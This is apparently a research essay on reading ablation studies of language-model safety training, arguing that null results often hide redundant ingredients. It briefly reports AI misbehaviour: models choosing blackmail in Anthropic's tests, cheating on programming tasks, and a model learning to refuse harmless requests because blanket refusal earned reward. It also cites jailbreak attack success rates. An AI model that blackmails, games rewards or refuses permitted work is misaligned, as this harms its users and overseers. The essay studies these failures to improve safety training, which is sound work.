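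Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports a similar comparison with a different result. The researchers trained the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with only SFT, on Gemini's own data mixture. They compared these models with the production versions, which also go through reinforcement learning and other stages. The tests covered unsafe responses, unnecessary refusals, ethical dilemmas, cheating on programming tasks and behaviour on 50,000 real user prompts.

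The scores were very similar, including on cheating, which people often blame on reinforcement learning. The researchers concluded that most of Gemini's safety properties seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together.

This result is stronger evidence than separate removals would be. If reinforcement learning and another late stage could each compensate for the other's absence, removing both would have revealed it. But SFT remained, and it may already have produced the safe behavior that the later stages could have produced without it. One Olmo 3 model went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning and ended with a fairly low unsafe rate, which suggests that this is possible.

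Readers of the post offered other explanations for the similar scores. Google's reinforcement learning for safety might be ineffective, or the tests might miss the behaviours it changes. Another reader asked how the models compare with pretraining alone, which matters because the experiment cannot show how much pretraining and SFT each contributed.

If the SFT data includes responses from models that had already been through reinforcement learning, the SFT-only model would imitate some of what those models had learned. Removing the reinforcement learning stage would therefore not remove all of its influence.

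Google DeepMind limits the claim to current versions of Gemini, and other models seem to differ. In *Beyond SFT* (2025), reinforcement learning consistently improved safety, including in Granite, a model with a different structure. Safety SFT sometimes harmed reasoning, depending on dataset quality. Reinforcement learning probably helps more when the SFT data is poor.

In some recipes, SFT and reinforcement learning overlap by design. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its o-series reasoning models to follow written safety rules. OpenAI starts with a model trained to be helpful without any safety data. The model answers prompts that include the relevant rules, and a reward model that is also given the rules selects the good answers. OpenAI then deletes the rules from the prompts and uses the selected answers for SFT, so the model has to learn the rules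 themselves. In the reinforcement learning stage, the same reward model scores new answers.

Both stages teach the same rules and rely on the same judge. If a developer removed the safety data from one stage, the other would still push the model towards answers that this judge prefers. Safety training as a whole could therefore be essential even if each removal caused only a small drop in safety. The helpful model at the start of the process shows approximately what happens without safety data in either stage.

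### Adding safety data one kind at a time

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model for safety from the start of pretraining. They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful) and made three new kinds of training data. They rewrote mildly unsafe text (scores 1 to 3) to explain the risks, turned the worst text into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and turned those dialogues into articles that teach moral lessons.

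Every model then had ordinary instruction training that included safety examples, followed by training on school mathematics, which tends to wear away a model's refusals. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. At the end, the rates were:

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% | |
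| Only the safest web text | 43.8% | +5.0 |
| With rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% | −10.2 |
| With refusal dialogues as well | 25.1% | −8.5 |
| With moral education as well | 20.0% | −5.1 |

Maini and colleagues write that moral education brought the largest gain. The model that included it did have the lowest rate, but it also had all the other data. Adding moral education lowered the rate by 5.1 points, from 25.1% to 20.0%, which is the smallest of the three improvements. Rewritten text lowered it by slightly more, 5.2 points, even when compared with ordinary web text.

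Moral education may have had the smallest effect only because the team added it last. The moral education articles and the refusal dialogues come from the same harmful text and teach much the same lesson. If the team had added the articles first, the articles might have received much of the credit that went to the dialogues. Training a model with the articles but without the dialogues would have settled this.

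Maini and colleagues found that training a model on only the safest text made it easier to attack. They suggest that a model which never sees unsafe material cannot learn how to respond to it. Tice and colleagues found that filtering had the opposite effect, but they removed writing about AI and measured the AI's own misconduct rather than its vulnerability to attack.

The timing of the test mattered even more than the order of the data:

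| Stage | Ordinary pretraining | Safety pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Before instruction training | 44% | 11% |
| After instruction training with safety examples | Near zero | Near zero |
| After further training on mathematics | 38.8% | About 8% |

In the first row, safety pretraining lowered the attack success rate by 33 points before the model had seen any safety examples in instruction training. In the second row, with those examples included, safety pretraining appears to have no effect. A team that looked only at the second row would have wrongly concluded that it was useless. Either ingredient can produce most of the reduction by itself, so the two are redundant causes of the low rate in the second row.

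This comparison is inexact because the team tested the earliest models by having them complete harmful text and the later ones by giving them requests. Still, it helps answer whether safety text in pretraining teaches safe behaviour or only protects what a model learns later, which Lu and colleagues left open. In this recipe, the safety text evidently taught some safe behaviour directly.

The last row supports Maini and colleagues' conclusion that safety tuning alone gives a false sense of safety. But safety tuning may still have a lasting effect when combined with safety pretraining. All the models in that row had safety tuning, so the 8% may depend on both.

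### One component with two different effects

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, studied a weakness of GRPO, which learns from score differences among several answers to the same prompt. If every answer is unsafe and gets the same score, the model has nothing to learn from. When each of G answers is safe with probability p, the chance that a group contains both safe and unsafe answers is

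1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

If the model answers a prompt safely only 1% of the time, about 8% of groups of eight answers will contain both safe and unsafe ones. The other 92% are nearly all entirely unsafe and provide no training signal.

The team's recipe, Beacon, adds four components to GRPO:

- Filtering keeps the sampled answers whose scores differ most.
- Reference training also trains the model directly on safe answers to harmful prompts.
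- Separate rewards score answers to harmful prompts only for safety, and answers to harmless prompts for usefulness and honesty too.
- A KL penalty limits drift on harmless prompts only.

The published table mixes recipes that build up from filtering with recipes that leave one component out. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it gives these results:

| Recipe | Safety error | Refusals of harmless prompts | Safe sampled answers |
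|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering only | 5.16% | 10.2% | 24.34% |
| Filtering and reference training | 2.36% | 14.4% | 49.74% |
| All four components | 1.88% | 1.2% | 50.64% |
| All except filtering | 5.42% | 1.4% | 50.46% |
| All except reference training | 4.68% | 1.6% | 50.38% |
| All except separate rewards | 2.04% | 7.8% | 50.32% |
| All except the KL penalty | 2.25% | 6.6% | 50.34% |

Chen and colleagues report that reference training raised the share of safe sampled answers from 24.34% to 49.74%, and they take this as evidence that it compensates for GRPO's missing signal. But removing reference training from the full recipe lowers the share by only 0.26 points, about a hundredth of that gain. The separate rewards, the KL penalty or both must have made up for its absence. The measure may also have reached its ceiling, since all the recipes except the first fall within one point of each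 other.

The safety error suggests the opposite. Reference training lowers it by 2.80 points whether it is added to filtering alone or to the other three components, so by this measure the rest of the recipe doesn't replace reference training at all.

That exact match deserves some caution because safety error apparently isn't defined the same way in every row of the column. Elsewhere in the paper, it is the average of four tests, including refusal of harmless prompts, and the full recipe's 1.88% is this average. But a model that refuses 14.4% of harmless prompts would average at least 3.6%, not 2.36%.

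The table includes one joint removal, of separate rewards and the KL penalty. Both are meant to prevent unnecessary refusals, so they might overlap. Removing the rewards raises such refusals by 6.6 points, removing the penalty raises them by 5.4, and removing both raises them by 13.2. The joint effect is 1.2 points larger than the sum of the separate effects. That difference is only three of the 250 harmless prompts in the test, so there is little sign that the two ingredients overlap, despite their shared purpose.

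Filtering and reference training are also both meant to restore the signal that GRPO lacks, but the table has no recipe that leaves out both. Other results in the paper suggest that this is the most important recipe missing from the table. Plain GRPO, with none of the four components, had a safety error of 15.52%, and the full recipe lowered it by 13.64 points. The four leave-one-out effects on safety error add up to only 6.87 points, about half that reduction. Filtering lowered the error by 10.36 points when it was the first component added, but removing it from the full recipe raised the error by only 3.54. Even if the doubtful column is somewhat inaccurate, some of Beacon's components probably overlap a good deal.

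### Removals with large effects

A large leave-one-out effect means that nothing left in the recipe could fully replace the missing ingredient. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) found such an effect in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, where they trained a small model to reason about whether requests were harmful. Their recipe begins with brief SFT and then uses reinforcement learning on a mix of harmful and harmless prompts, with a different reward for each kind.

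In early runs, Kim and colleagues used only harmful prompts and rewarded safe answers. The reward soon stopped rising, the responses became much shorter, and the model began to refuse harmless requests. Refusing everything was an easy way to earn the reward. The final recipe has a weak KL penalty and deliberately light SFT. If the early runs had these too, the two together were not enough to prevent the collapse.

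Harmless prompts were therefore necessary in this recipe, but they would not have been sufficient, because training on them alone would not teach a model to refuse anything. Each kind of prompt makes the other more useful, since the model learns to refuse from the harmful prompts and learns when not to from the harmless ones.

How large an effect looks can depend entirely on the measure. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested SFT with and without 100 harmless examples. Adding them greatly reduced unnecessary refusals, but the attack success rate was similarly low with or without them, at 4.0–7.3%. Measuring only attack success would have missed the benefit of the harmless examples.

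*SAVeR²* (2026) protects a model's general abilities during safety training by adding ordinary reasoning data and adjusting the safety updates so that they interfere less with reasoning. When the researchers removed either ingredient, general ability fell and safety did not improve to compensate. So neither ingredient could fully replace the other, although they may partly overlap.

Large effects in one model may not carry over to another. *ThinkSafe* (2026) trained models on their own written reasoning about safety and found that the effect of removing this reasoning varied. In the smallest Qwen3 model, removing it slightly improved the average safety test result, from 29.6% to 27.0% (lower is safer), and reduced the reasoning score from 44.0% to 42.0%.

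A comparison can also exaggerate an effect by changing several things at once. Maini and colleagues inserted warning tags into unsafe text during pretraining, and the attack success rate after mathematics training was about 8%. When they used the tags only in later fine-tuning, the rate was about 30%. They attribute the difference to the timing of the tags. But the second model had standard pretraining, so it apparently also lacked the rewritten text, refusal dialogues and moral education included in the first model's pretraining.

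In the earlier results, the rate with all three kinds of data but no tags was 20.0%, so a fairer estimate is that the tags lowered it by about 12 points, not 22. Some of that drop may come from a method the team also developed for generating text, which avoids continuations likely to lead to a warning tag. This method would not work without the tags.

### Rival explanations of success

These studies seem to disagree about which training stage makes models safe. Maini and colleagues emphasize pretraining, Google DeepMind emphasizes SFT, and *Beyond SFT* favours reinforcement learning. If the stages have overlapping effects, all three could be right about their own models. Pretraining looks unimportant immediately after safety tuning, but important once later training has eroded that tuning. Reinforcement learning looks important when SFT was poor but not when it was thorough.

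If removing an ingredient has no effect, that result can refute the claim that the ingredient is necessary. The Gemini experiment is good evidence that Gemini doesn't need reinforcement learning to reach its present scores on those safety tests. It isn't evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning from human feedback made earlier assistants safe, because those assistants had different supervised fine-tuning data and base models. It also doesn't rule out that reinforcement learning could make Gemini safe.

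Removing an ingredient can show that the remaining ones aren't sufficient if the effect is large. In Anthropic's tests, models that had only pretraining and generic chat training chose blackmail up to 65% of the time. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the view that pretraining on human text makes models well-behaved almost by default, at least in this kind of scenario. It doesn't refute Garriga-Alonso's more modest version, in which later training still has to nudge the model towards the good. The difficult-advice dataset contained only 3 million tokens, which is a very small nudge compared with pretraining.

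The 19% misalignment rate without the response rewrite doesn't distinguish between these explanations either. Claude itself wrote the careful accounts of ethical reasoning in the rewritten responses, and it could do so because it had already learned from human writing and human feedback. The result therefore doesn't show that those accounts are what make Claude safe. People who credit pretraining, RLHF or the new dataset could all have predicted that rewriting the responses would help.

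## Telling a redundant ingredient from an inert one

When a team removes an ingredient and the model gets no worse, the ingredient may be inert, or another ingredient may have made up for its absence. Calling it inert is the much stronger claim because, in the earlier notation, ingredient i is inert only if v(S with i) = v(S) for every set S of the other ingredients. An ordinary ablation tests only the largest S, which contains all the other ingredients. One clear difference in any recipe proves that the ingredient isn't inert, but a team could find no difference in several recipes and still miss the one where it matters. The most useful experiments therefore use recipes in which a redundant ingredient should have a visible effect and an inert one should have none.

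### Two ingredients with the same null result

Suppose a company's training recipe has eight ingredients that might help its assistant refuse harmful requests. They include refusal examples in SFT and documents, added late in pretraining, that describe the company's safety rules. Training ends with a reward stage that favours safe answers. The finished assistant complies with 10 of 1,000 harmful requests. If the team leaves out only the refusal examples or only the policy documents, it complies with 11.

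The simplest follow-up is to add each ingredient on its own to a minimal recipe, which here has none of the eight. If the refusal examples are redundant, they should help a great deal when no other ingredient has the same effect. An inert ingredient should still do nothing. The minimal model complies with 600 requests. With only the refusal examples added, it complies with 80. With only the policy documents added, it complies with 595, and chance could easily produce a difference of five.

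The team suspects that the reward stage can replace the refusal examples. If so, removing both should do far more damage than the separate removals suggest. The table shows this test and three others, in failures per 1,000 requests:

| Change to the experiment | Both ingredients present | No refusal examples | No policy documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| No reward stage | 25 | 310 | 26 |
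| Reward stage cut to a tenth of its length | 18 | 95 | 18 |
| Harder requests | 60 | 140 | 62 |
| Further training on mathematics | 40 | 150 | 41 |

Removing the reward stage alone raises failures from 10 to 25, and removing the refusal examples alone raises them to 11. If the two ingredients acted independently, removing both should leave about 26 failures, or 27.5 if their effects multiply rather than add. Removing both actually leaves 310, so the refusal examples are redundant and the reward stage is their substitute. Removing the policy documents and the reward stage together should also leave about 26 failures, and it does, so the reward stage does not appear to be substituting for the policy documents.

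The policy documents could still matter if they work only in combination with another ingredient and something else can replace that combination. For example, they might help only a model that has also read stories about well-behaved AIs, and the reward stage might be able to replace the documents and stories together. Removing the documents from the full recipe would then have no effect because the reward stage would make up for the loss, and adding them to the minimal recipe would have no effect because the stories would be missing. Removing both the documents and the reward stage would reveal the documents' effect, since the stories would still be there. The result of 26 rules out this possibility, which the result of 595 could not.

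In practice, some training ingredients depend on others. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added short first-person comments, in which an assistant judges the text by a written constitution, to about 10% of pretraining documents. The benefits shrank when the later fine-tuning data did not match the character the comments had established. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares several orders of training stages but always starts with SFT, because every later stage and test relies on the model answering with an option number, which SFT teaches. A minimal recipe should therefore keep whatever an ingredient needs to work and leave out only its possible substitutes.

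### Weaker substitutes, harder tests and more training

Removing a substitute can break a recipe, but weakening it is often enough to reveal the other ingredient's effect. In the example, shortening the reward stage raises the effect of the refusal examples from one failure to 77, while the policy documents still have no effect. A team can also keep a stage but neutralize its content. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, the stages before the last one normally used balanced data, so most models entered the last stage with no strong preference for either of the two groups whose values the study compared. This made it possible for the last stage to show an effect.

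Testing several doses of an ingredient is more reliable than testing one. Sam and colleagues found that models trained on more safety data during pretraining were not consistently safer, so the result at a single reduced dose might be unusual.

A harder test can reveal a redundant ingredient without further changes to the training recipe. If the substitute works on plain requests but not disguised ones, removing the redundant ingredient will cause failures on the disguised ones. The choice of test mattered in an experiment by Minder and colleagues, who trained models with the comments throughout pretraining, only in its last phase, at both times, or not at all. Against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, late comments alone protected at least as well as early ones alone. A developer who used both and tested only jailbreaks could conclude that the early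 comments were unnecessary.

The early comments mattered much more on moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. Models with early comments made safer choices on these dilemmas than models with only late ones, which did no better than models with none. Minder and colleagues also found that this advantage grew from about 4 points in a model with 1.7 billion parameters to 19 points in one with 3 billion, which had also trained on five times as much text, so a null result from a small trial run may not hold at full size.

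Two tests of the same behaviour can disagree about the direction of a change. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model on school mathematics. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers much less often than the original on SORRY-Bench but more often on another set of requests. Results can also depend on how a model generates text. When Sam and colleagues attacked their models with optimized strings of characters, the timing of the safety data made no noticeable difference under ordinary generation but a large difference when the models used Maini and colleagues' method for avoiding warning tags.

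The test should also be new to the model. Lu and colleagues found that 196 of the 1,000 prompts in one of their refusal tests also appeared in the source of their safety text, and excluded them from their main results.

Further training can expose redundancy by weakening what the substitute taught. In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B with DPO on different numbers of preference examples and then sent it 100 harmful requests. The attack success rate was 0% with either 22,500 or 65,600 examples, so the extra 43,100 seemed to do nothing. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, the rate was 53% with 22,500 examples and 15% with 65,600. (The paper's main text gives 33% instead of 53%, which would still leave a clear gap.) The extra examples were of the same kind as the others and could presumably have taught refusal without them, so redundancy is a natural explanation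 for why they made no difference at first.

Still, this test is generally less decisive than removing the ingredients together. If a gap opens during further training, the ingredient may only protect what the model learned from other ingredients, which was one explanation for Lu and colleagues' results. If no gap opens, the further training may have been too mild to erode anything, as it may have been for Tice and colleagues' models.

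### Removing a cause and injecting it

Researchers who study the inside of trained networks face the same problem. Mueller proposed two separate tests for each part, switching it off when it is active and injecting strong activity into it when it isn't. The part counts as a cause if the first test weakens the behaviour or the second produces it.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains how to test a part of a model with pairs of prompts. For example, a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" and "The Louvre is in" with "Paris". To test whether a part is necessary, a researcher removes its contribution by running the Colosseum prompt with the part's activity from the Louvre prompt, then checks whether the model still answers "Rome". To test whether the part is sufficient, the researcher injects its contribution by running the Louvre prompt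 with the part's activity from the Colosseum prompt, then checks whether the answer changes to "Rome".

Using both tests separates cases that either one would confuse:

| How the causes combine | Remove one | Inject one |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | No effect | Effect |
| Both are necessary | Effect | No effect |
| Their effects add up | Effect | Effect |
| Neither does anything | No effect | No effect |

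Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used this scheme to sort the connections inside GPT-2 small. They checked the result by removing one or two connections that led to the same part of the model. Removing one did little when they had classified either connection as enough, and removing two did much more damage than removing one when they had classified the effects as additive. The groups in which either connection was enough are good candidates for the overdetermination that Mueller had not yet seen confirmed in a large language model, although GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards.

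In training, injecting a cause means adding it to a minimal recipe, so the two columns correspond to the leave-one-out and add-one-in effects. Real effects are rarely exactly zero, so the classification depends on how small an effect must be for the team to ignore it. In Tice and colleagues' base models, filtering lowered misalignment by 17.9 points on its own and by 1.9 points when combined with the aligned documents. A team that ignores effects below two points would say that either ingredient is enough, while a team with a one-point threshold would say that their effects add up. Chen and colleagues had a similar problem and tried to reduce it by selecting equal numbers of connections in the removal and injection tests.

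Injection can also bring in more than the researcher intends. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the activity of a late part of a model already reflects everything that earlier parts sent to it. Similarly, if the finished assistant wrote the refusal examples, adding them to a minimal training recipe would also add some of what the reward stage taught the assistant. Examples from people or from a model that never went through the reward stage would avoid this.

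### Choosing which recipes to train

A recipe with eight ingredients has 8 single removals, 28 pairs and 256 combinations, counting the full recipe and the empty one. If each required its own pretraining run, at the $35,000 that Tice and colleagues paid, one run of each would cost $280,000 for the single removals, $980,000 for the pairs and about $9 million for all the combinations. Ingredients added after pretraining are much cheaper to test because the runs can share a base model. Statisticians call the full set of combinations a factorial design, and a team can train a chosen fraction of it, as Sengupta did with 16 of 32 combinations.

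Some pairs can be tested without extra training runs. In the example, the reward stage comes last, so a checkpoint saved just before it is a model without the reward stage. In the run without refusal examples, that checkpoint lacks both ingredients, and testing it gives the 310 failures in the table. The company can also delete a system prompt without retraining if it uses the prompt only after training. If two of the eight ingredients are the final stage and such a prompt, and the others act earlier, the single-removal runs are enough to test 13 of the 28 pairs.

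Knowing how the ingredients work can narrow down the other 15. Two datasets from the same source are likely to overlap, as are two stages that use the same judge, or two restrictions on how far the model can drift. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern inside GPT-2 small. When either of two connections was enough, both nearly always came from parts with the same function, whereas connections that were both necessary typically came from parts with different functions.

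Measuring what each ingredient changes is a more reliable way to find overlap than comparing the ingredients' purposes. Beacon's separate rewards and KL penalty barely overlapped even though they shared a purpose, while LoRA and the KL penalty overlap despite their different purposes. Without the refusal examples, the company's model fails 310 requests instead of 25 before the reward stage, but afterward it fails almost the same number as it does when trained with them. The next pair to test is therefore the refusal examples and the reward stage. Without the policy documents, the model fails 26 requests before the reward stage, so there is no sign that the reward stage is compensating for them.

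Greedy search needs even fewer runs. The team removes one ingredient and, if the result is good enough, leaves it out permanently before trying the next, so eight ingredients take only eight runs after the full recipe. Mueller calls greedy search a reasonable compromise when testing every combination is impossible, and it can find a small recipe that works. But its results are misleading about the ingredients it discards. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) tested a greedy algorithm on a toy network in which either of two inputs was enough. The algorithm dropped the first input it tried and kept the other.

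Suppose the company accepts up to 20 extra failures at each step. If it tests the refusal examples first, it will drop them and then keep the reward stage, because removing that as well would add 299 failures. If it tests the reward stage first, it will drop that and keep the refusal examples. Whichever ingredient it drops will look inert. Running the search in both orders would show that the order determines which one is dropped. The company should also compare every step with the original recipe, since eight steps that each add an acceptable 20 failures could add 160 in total.

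Greedy search can also start from a minimal recipe and add whatever helps. It then misses causes that work only together, because neither helps when the team adds it alone.

### Estimating a stage's effect without retraining

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, developed a way to estimate the effect of a training stage from records of a single run. They define the effect as the finished model's performance minus the performance it would have had if the updates in that stage had not happened and all the others had. The method has four steps:

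1. Record how much each update in the stage changed the model's weights.
2. Estimate how later updates carried that change forward, using the curvature of the training loss, which indicates how a small change in the weights would have altered later updates.
3. Multiply the resulting change in the final weights by the slope of the performance measure.
4. Add up the results for every update in the stage.

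The first two steps don't depend on the test question, so Zhang and colleagues can reuse them for any number of questions. To check the estimates, they retrained models with one stage skipped. The correlation between estimated and actual effects averaged 0.95 on handwritten digits and ranged from 0.55 to 0.98 on photographs of faces, online comments and chest X-rays. The possible error grows rapidly with the amount of training that follows the stage, so the method is least reliable for early stages such as pretraining. They leave open whether the method will work for very large models.

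The method has the leave-one-out problem because, by definition, it keeps every other stage in place. It also always estimates the interaction between stages as zero. Its estimates are sums over individual updates, so the estimated effect of skipping two stages is always the sum of their separate estimates.

A simple case shows how large the error can be. Suppose a model starts with log-odds of −3 for refusing a harmful request, and each of two safety stages adds 6. The finished model has log-odds of 9 and refuses 99.99% of the time. With one stage skipped it would refuse 95.3% of the time, and with both skipped, 4.7%. The method uses the slope at the finished model, where the refusal rate is so close to 100% that it hardly changes:

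| Stages skipped | Actual loss | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 4.7 points | 0.07 points |
| Both | 95.2 points | 0.15 points |

The checks against retraining could not have revealed this, because they compared the estimates with the effects of skipping one stage at a time. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues split training into ten stages and retrained without several of them at once, choosing those that seemed to teach a misleading shortcut, such as using gender to predict hair colour. The models relied on the shortcut less. But the researchers chose the stages with the strongest scores, and a redundant stage would have had a weak score.

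A high score is therefore useful evidence that a stage mattered, while a score near zero is as ambiguous as an ablation that shows no effect. A team could reduce the ambiguity by training one model without the suspected substitute and recalculating the scores for that run. It could also train models with different combinations of stages. For example, *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* compares SFT alone, SFT followed by DPO or by GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. These five sequences show what DPO and GRPO each do with and without the other, but not what either would do without SFT.

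### Objections to looking for redundancy

People who favor an ingredient can explain away every null result by claiming that another ingredient compensated for its removal, and with seven others they have many candidates. The team should make them name the substitute and predict a result before the next run. For example, they might predict at least 100 failures without both the policy documents and the reward stage. When the result is 26, that claim has failed. They can propose another substitute, but the result for the minimal recipe already counts against them, because a backup must be able to do the job when its substitutes are gone, and the policy documents could not.

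A team can also check whether its tests can detect redundancy. Mueller suggests building toy models with known redundant causes and using them to develop better methods. The team could do something similar by putting half of a safety dataset into SFT and a matching half into DPO. If the tests don't show that the two halves are substitutes, null results for other ingredients are only weak evidence that those ingredients are inert.

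A developer who only wants to know whether they can drop one ingredient can rely on the leave-one-out effect as long as the rest of the recipe keeps working as it did in the test. Suppose the reward stage malfunctions in one release out of twenty, and the model then behaves as if that stage had been left out. Dropping the refusal examples causes one extra failure per 1,000 requests in a normal release and 285 in a bad one. The average across releases is about 15, so the leave-one-out effect understates the increase in failures by a factor of about 15.

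Simpler recipes also have advantages. Every ingredient takes time to maintain and may have side effects, such as unnecessary refusals, and each new one doubles the number of combinations. Redundancy alone is therefore not a sufficient reason to keep an ingredient, as the case of filtering and aligned documents showed. A backup is worth keeping mainly if it still works after something disables the main safeguard. If further training on mathematics erases the effects of both, the developer gains little by keeping both. When a team drops a redundant ingredient, it should record what the substitute was, so that anyone who later wants to remove the substitute knows to test the old ingredient again.

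### When to accept a null result

A null result must first be precise. In the example, 11 failures against 10 is compatible with a true increase of about 10 per 1,000, which would double the failure rate. The team should decide in advance how large an increase it could tolerate, then test enough requests to rule out anything larger. It also needs repeated training runs, especially if it measures safety after further training. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found that seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup caused surprisingly large variation in safety results.

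If the team only wants to drop one ingredient and expects the rest of the recipe to stay the same, a precise null result on the behaviours it cares about is enough. The team doesn't need to know whether the ingredient was redundant or inert.

Before calling the ingredient inert, the team should also check that it has no effect in a minimal recipe that includes its likely partners and still fails often enough to leave room for improvement. The ingredient should have no effect when the team removes its most plausible substitutes, and none on tests of what it was meant to do. The team can then reasonably treat it as inert for those behaviours and models of that size, even without trying all 256 combinations. Anyone who disagrees should propose a specific recipe in which the ingredient would matter.

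How much of this work is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong conclusion could do. A second experiment is hardly necessary for a dataset that teaches tidy formatting, because users would soon notice a mistake and the developer could put the data back. But if an ingredient guards against rare but severe failures, it is worth testing in at least one joint removal, because those failures might not appear in ordinary testing or early use.
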